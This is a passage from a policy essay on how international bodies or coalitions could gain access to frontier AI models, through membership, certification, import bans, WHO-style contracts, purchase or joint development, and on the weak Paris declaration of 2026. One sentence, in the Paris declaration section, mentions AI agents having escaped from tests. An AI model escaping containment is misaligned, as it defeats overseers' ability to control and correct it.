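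Such a coalition would be most likely to succeed if the home government did not strongly object. The United States did not block the EU's order against Microsoft, for example. If the US government forbade the tests, closing the market would punish the developer for obeying American law, and the coalition's own hospitals and businesses would lose the model. The coalition would have even less influence over supply, because refusing to buy a model would put no pressure on a government that already wants to keep it from foreigners.

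Open-weight models are easier to deal with because, once a developer has published the weights, the coalition can download and test them without anyone's permission, and its members can run them on their own computers. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so a coalition shut out of American models could still learn a good deal from Chinese ones.

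## Obtaining access through conditions and contracts

An international body that cannot order developers to share their technology may still get access if it controls something that developers or countries want. The table lists four ways to do this. The developer's home government can obstruct all of them.

| Method | Who offers what | What happens on refusal | Who can still stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
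| Membership | Developers supply models to countries that accept common rules | The country does not get the guaranteed supply | Countries that can buy or build models elsewhere, and developers that do not join |
| Market access | Countries admit models that meet common rules | The model stays off those countries' markets | Developers with enough customers elsewhere |
| Contract | The body supplies something scarce, and companies promise part of their output in return | The company does not get the scarce item | Companies that can find it somewhere else |
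| Purchase or joint development | The body pays for capacity, or members build a model together | The body tries another supplier or does without | Any developer, and any country that does not want to pay |

### Access as a reward for membership

Altman's forum would reward countries that follow its rules with access to the best models. In 2023, CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* described an earlier version of this idea by Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Under his plan, governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models, and monitor who trains the most capable ones. Countries that joined would get easier access to strong models for scientific work, but not for making biological weapons.

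Carl Robichaud, who worked on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that most countries valued the IAEA mainly for its assistance, but that he could not see what market failure an AI agency would correct. His objection was fair in 2023, when most countries could buy access to the leading models. It has looked weaker since June 2026, when a US export order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers overnight. Countries now have a reason to want guaranteed access, but a developer cannot guarantee it without its government's support.

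The forum would also have to decide whether developers could sell to countries that did not join. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, 15% of it from non-members. If the forum bars these sales, the developer loses $3 billion a year, and a competitor outside the forum can take the customers. If the forum allows the sales, countries gain little from joining beyond priority when capacity is short.

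Members would also be taking a risk, because the developer could end the supply in an afternoon. By then a country might have passed new laws, admitted inspectors and cancelled a model of its own, all of which would be slow to reverse. A contract could discourage the developer from leaving for commercial reasons by requiring a year's notice and a large refund, but it would not help if the developer's government banned the export.

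The United States could make the offer more credible by granting all members a standing export licence, though any president would probably insist on a right to suspend it in an emergency. Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). He might accept a forum led by the United States, but members would then depend on the government most able to cut off their access.

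China could stay out because it has its own developers. Countries content with open-weight models could also stay out, since they can keep running those models whatever the forum decides. The offer would probably appeal most to American allies that need the strongest models for cyber defence, and many of them already follow similar rules.

### Certifying countries or inspecting projects

Countries that import AI can also set conditions. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a way to do this. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for how governments oversee AI and check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. It would certify the country, or jurisdiction, and leave the national regulator to inspect companies.

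Certification would matter because members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. A government that wanted to protect its exports would then have a strong reason to regulate its AI companies properly.

Aviation has a similar system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other countries' aviation regulators meet international standards. In January 2014 it downgraded India, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until India regained its rating in April 2015. The FAA was judging India's regulator, but the airlines lost business, so they had a reason to press their government for improvements.

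This approach spares AI developers from having to show their weights to foreign inspectors, but it requires other countries to trust each developer's home regulator, which may want to protect a national champion. The import ban would also be very hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. If the United States were uncertified, the ban could also cover a large share of world trade.

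Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would look at individual companies and data centres, and might eventually inspect them itself. He thinks his plan differs from Trager's only in degree. The agency would develop safety standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access. Access could include training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for the public good, so it resembles the IAEA's technical assistance more than a right to access anyone's model.

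Belfield expected the agency to grow in five steps:

1. National AI safety institutes test the next generation of models.
2. The institutes share data and methods, and test models together.
3. Governments agree on risk thresholds and common safeguards at AI summits.
4. Monitors compare what companies have promised with what they publish and with independent findings. They also try out remote checks on computing.
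5. Auditors visit data centres, initially to make sure that nobody has tampered with the monitoring features on the chips.

He wrote in 2024, and the first step has largely happened. The second depends on governments letting each other's institutes see new models. In September 2026, the United States briefly stopped Britain's institute from seeing them.

Access to chips would be the main incentive to take part. A government could bar domestic developers from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips unless they accepted oversight. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow exports of the best chips only to countries that complied with the agency's safeguards. A country that refused could still use AI but would struggle to train a frontier model.

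This would be a powerful incentive for most countries but a weak one for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. Belfield builds his agreement on existing American export controls, so the United States would enforce it rather than submit to it. Other countries control some essential steps in chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed the Norwegian-Finnish call. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and the Dutch government would be very unlikely to risk a trade war with the United States to get a model tested.

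China is the other difficult case because it is building its own chip industry. Speaking to CyberScoop in 2023, Trager warned against "grand visions for what export restrictions can do". Export controls did not stop China from developing nuclear weapons.

### The cost of shutting out a leading model

Countries could also bar any model that has not passed shared tests. How much a country loses by barring a model depends on how much better that model is than the best one it still allows.

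Suppose one million people in a country would use the leading model at work, and it would save each of them an hour a week more than the best permitted alternative. If an hour of their work is worth $40, excluding the model costs the country about $2.1 billion a year. If each user would have paid $30 a month, the developer loses $360 million a year in revenue, so the country loses almost six times as much as the developer.

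If the alternative is nearly as good and the difference is only five minutes a week, the country loses about $170 million a year, less than half of what the developer loses. A ban is therefore most credible when several developers offer similar models and least credible when one developer is far ahead, which is also when governments would most want to test the leader's model.

This calculation leaves out security. Criminals abroad could use the excluded model to look for weaknesses in the country's hospitals and banks, while the people defending those institutions had to use a weaker one. The government might make an exception for its own cyber-defence agency, but the developer could refuse to serve the agency until the ban ended.

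A coalition can reduce these losses by holding back only new versions. People keep using the last model that passed and wait a few weeks for the improvement. The developer still has a reason to cooperate, because a delay gives competitors time to catch up. The coalition would need firm deadlines for its own testers, or businesses would soon demand exemptions.

The members would also need to act together, because each would be tempted to admit the model early and attract companies from its neighbours. The EU can prevent this within its single market because its rules bind all its members. The governments that signed the September call have no such arrangement.

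### The Brookings case for enforceable standards

Tom Wheeler's remark that a voluntary rule is only a suggestion comes from Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (1 July 2026). The commentary recommends that the G7 accept Hassabis's offer of a US-led standards body, but that governments and civil society help write the standards and that the standards be enforceable.

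The commentary also calls for conditions that cover more than safety. Companies that control models and computing power would have to meet "behavioral standards" on competition and innovation. Examples include interconnection for application developers, open access to necessary computing power, and audits of the companies' conduct.

Interconnection could become a form of compulsory user access, similar to what the EU required of Microsoft. An independent company might get the right to connect its medical software to a frontier model on fair terms. This goes further than any proposal from developers or governments towards making developers serve other companies. But the commentary does not say who would set the price, or whether companies outside the G7 would benefit.

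Its two precedents also work differently from each other. The Financial Action Task Force can put a country on a blacklist, which makes foreign banks wary of handling its payments, while the Basel committee relies on national regulators. (The commentary says that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis. In fact, central bankers set it up in 1974, and the rules known as Basel III followed the crisis.)

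Blacklisting works best against countries that depend on the system. A small country that loses easy access to dollars and euros has a strong reason to change its laws. A similar list for AI could put pressure on countries that buy models or chips, but much less on the United States and China, which supply them. The Basel approach looks more promising because a national regulator can fine a developer or stop a release, but it still needs the American regulator to take part.

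Karadeglija reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke to other leaders about a similar idea, a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. Carney once chaired the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and has no legal power over banks.

### The Paris declaration

The Paris Call of November 2026 tested how much developers would accept without such conditions. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text, in which several promises are weaker than the summaries suggested.

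Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives testers a week could presumably keep doing so. The text does not mention model weights, a minimum testing period or a right for any particular institute to see a model.

Developers make a firmer promise on shutdowns, committing to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. These mechanisms are useful after a year in which agents escaped from tests, but they cannot cover open-weight models that others have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the risk that people will strip the safeguards from such models, and they want to address it while preserving the benefits of open weights.

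On incidents, the signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but they set no deadline for reports. They see value in agreeing on how to classify incidents and in quickly sharing information about serious cyberattacks and losses of control. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

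The text also commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, and to do so under those authorities' oversight. This leaves enforcement to each country. A government can hold a company to strong rules if it has them, but the text gives no new power to a government without any.

It is not even clear who signed. The official accounts disagree:

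| Account | Countries | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch government | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia |
| Canadian government | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway | The same nine, plus Sakana AI |

The Canadian list appears in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), a Turkish news report, and Stanciuc gives the same names. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the supporters, as the Dutch list does. The lists may differ because the Dutch one includes every national leader at the meeting. Its nine countries are France, the host, and the eight whose leaders attended according to ABC Color. It is therefore uncertain whether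 Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone signed.

No source lists the United States, China, Google or Meta among the declaration's signatories. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the declaration can be without them. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

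Governments could give some of the promises legal force without a new treaty. A health ministry that buys a model could make the supplier promise, in the purchase contract, to admit evaluators and report incidents within a fixed time. A supplier that broke the promise would owe damages or lose the contract. This would bind only developers that want government business, but most of the large ones do.

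### Flu vaccines in return for virus samples

The WHO has used contracts in this way to obtain promises of vaccines. Flu viruses change constantly, so manufacturers need recent samples to make a vaccine that works. Laboratories around the world send samples to a network that the WHO coordinates, and the network passes suitable viruses on to companies.

Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus around the end of 2006, after learning that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesia was supplying virus samples for a vaccine it might not be able to afford or even obtain. After four years of talks, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

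Laboratories inside the network share flu viruses with pandemic potential under one standard contract. A company outside the network must sign another with the WHO before it can receive them. Makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of these commitments:

- Donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO as they produce it.
- Reserve at least 10% for the WHO at an affordable price.
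- Donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral medicine.
- Reserve an agreed number of courses at an affordable price.
- License their technology and know-how to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms.
- Grant royalty-free licences to those manufacturers or to the WHO.

The WHO can negotiate vaccine shares between 5% and 20%. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when the framework began. Makers of other products, such as diagnostic tests, have a separate list of options.

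If a factory makes 20 million doses a week during a pandemic, a 10% commitment gives the WHO two million doses every week from the start. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the WHO had to rely on donations. It delivered 78 million doses to 77 countries, but the first arrived only in January 2010, after infections had peaked in many places. In the late 2010s, the WHO estimated that its contracts would provide around 400 million doses in the next flu pandemic.

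The framework includes technology transfer only as an option, and companies have mostly chosen to promise products instead. An AI developer with a similar choice would probably offer computing time or API access and keep its weights private.

A company that refuses to sign gets no samples from the network. It may still find the virus elsewhere, or it may not need a physical sample, because a laboratory can build the parts it needs from the virus's genetic sequence. Companies designed the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 this way. The contract covers biological materials, so a company that used only a published sequence could avoid it.

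Nobody has tested the promises, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011. A manufacturer's home government could also delay deliveries. In 2009 the Australian government made the manufacturer CSL meet Australia's needs before it exported vaccine to the United States. A contract with the WHO would not stop a government from doing the same.

### The Pandemic Agreement's unfinished annex

Members of the WHO have tried to extend this bargain to other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as legally binding. Participating companies would sign contracts to make 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that share, and the WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices. The agreement promotes the transfer of technology and know-how only "as mutually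 agreed", which it defines as willingly undertaken.

The details are in an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, which members have not finished. In May 2026 they asked for up to another year. According to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, so it is not yet legally binding.

Negotiators met again in July and still disagreed about the contracts. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that users of the shared material would not have to sign enforceable standard contracts with the WHO. Developed countries also wanted to let people use genetic sequences anonymously. Open access helps scientists work quickly in an emergency, but the WHO cannot collect a share of a company's vaccine if it does not know that the company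 used the data.

The September round also ended without consensus, although Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that positions were getting closer. Delegates discussed which laboratories and databases should take part and who would advise on the system. They had not settled which pathogens the annex would cover, and the draft still had a note about possibly excluding flu viruses, which have their own framework.

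After another meeting in November, members repeated that they wanted to finish the annex in time for the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). That would be two years after they adopted the main agreement. The United States, which began leaving the WHO in January 2025, took no part in the final talks on the agreement.

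An AI body would first need something as useful to AI developers as samples of a new flu virus are to vaccine makers. Data may be the best candidate. For example, forty countries could pool anonymised hospital records, recordings in languages that are scarce online, and scientific measurements. A developer that wanted to train on this data would have to promise access for evaluators and, say, 5% of the resulting model's capacity.

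Developers might accept the conditions if the data were valuable enough, but they could also buy similar data or generate their own. The body would have to keep the data on its own computers and let developers train on it there, because one leaked copy would end its bargaining power. It is often hard to prove which data a developer used to train a model, so the body would face much the same problem as the WHO does with anonymous access to genetic sequences.

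### Buying access or building a model

If a developer is willing to sell access, the simplest method is to pay for it. In the earlier example, 40 countries shared 500 billion tokens a day. At the normal price of $5 per million tokens, that would cost about $910 million a year, or $23 million per country. The total is nearly twice the IAEA's regular budget, but the developer would have no property claim and little reason to sue.

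Besides a discount, a large buyer could ask for a contract that guarantees a share of capacity at busy times, includes each new model within a month of its release, requires the developer to pay if the supply stops, and gives evaluators access. Buying from developers in several countries would protect members if one government banned exports, although they would have to adapt their software to more than one model.

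The body would need to buy computing capacity early. COVAX, the international programme that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries, aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021 but did not deliver its first billion until January 2022. Rich countries had already ordered much of the early supply. India then restricted vaccine exports for months from March 2021 to meet its own needs, which limited deliveries from the Serum Institute, one of the programme's main suppliers. Computing capacity could run short in the same way during a cyber emergency, when every country would want more at once.

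If members developed a model jointly, they would own it and not have to persuade a company to share it. Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would train frontier models at highly secure sites, beginning with a pilot project and eventually absorbing the remaining frontier projects. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or to separate national projects.

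The partnership would be voluntary at first, but access to advanced chips would be an important reason to join. A company that preferred independence might no longer be able to get enough of them. Countries outside the alliance would have no right to the model, and the United States would have great influence over who used it. A project without the United States could make its own rules, but it would have to find the chips and the money. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

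Existing public projects are much smaller. In 2024, a French government commission proposed a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing infrastructure in developing countries. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, founding members launched Current AI, a public-interest AI platform. It supports data, model development, computing power, training and finance, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Current AI started with about $400 million, which could pay for useful shared tools but not for a frontier model. The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's statement.

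Some governments prefer to invest at home. Global News reports that Canada announced a $1.6 billion investment in the Canadian developer Cohere before its autumn 2026 budget. This gives the government influence over a supplier subject to Canadian law, though few countries have a company like Cohere to invest in.

In a brief of 22 November 2026, summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), a UN scientific panel suggested that countries could take a cheaper approach by using existing systems, adapting open-weight models or building smaller ones for particular tasks. It called the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models uncertain. It also thought countries were investing too little in data, which they can reuse with any model they choose. A country with a modest budget can adapt an open model to a local language on rented computers.

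This is probably better advice for a clinic or a tax office than waiting for an international body to obtain the newest model. That advice helps less with cyber defence, where a country may need a model as strong as the one its attackers use.
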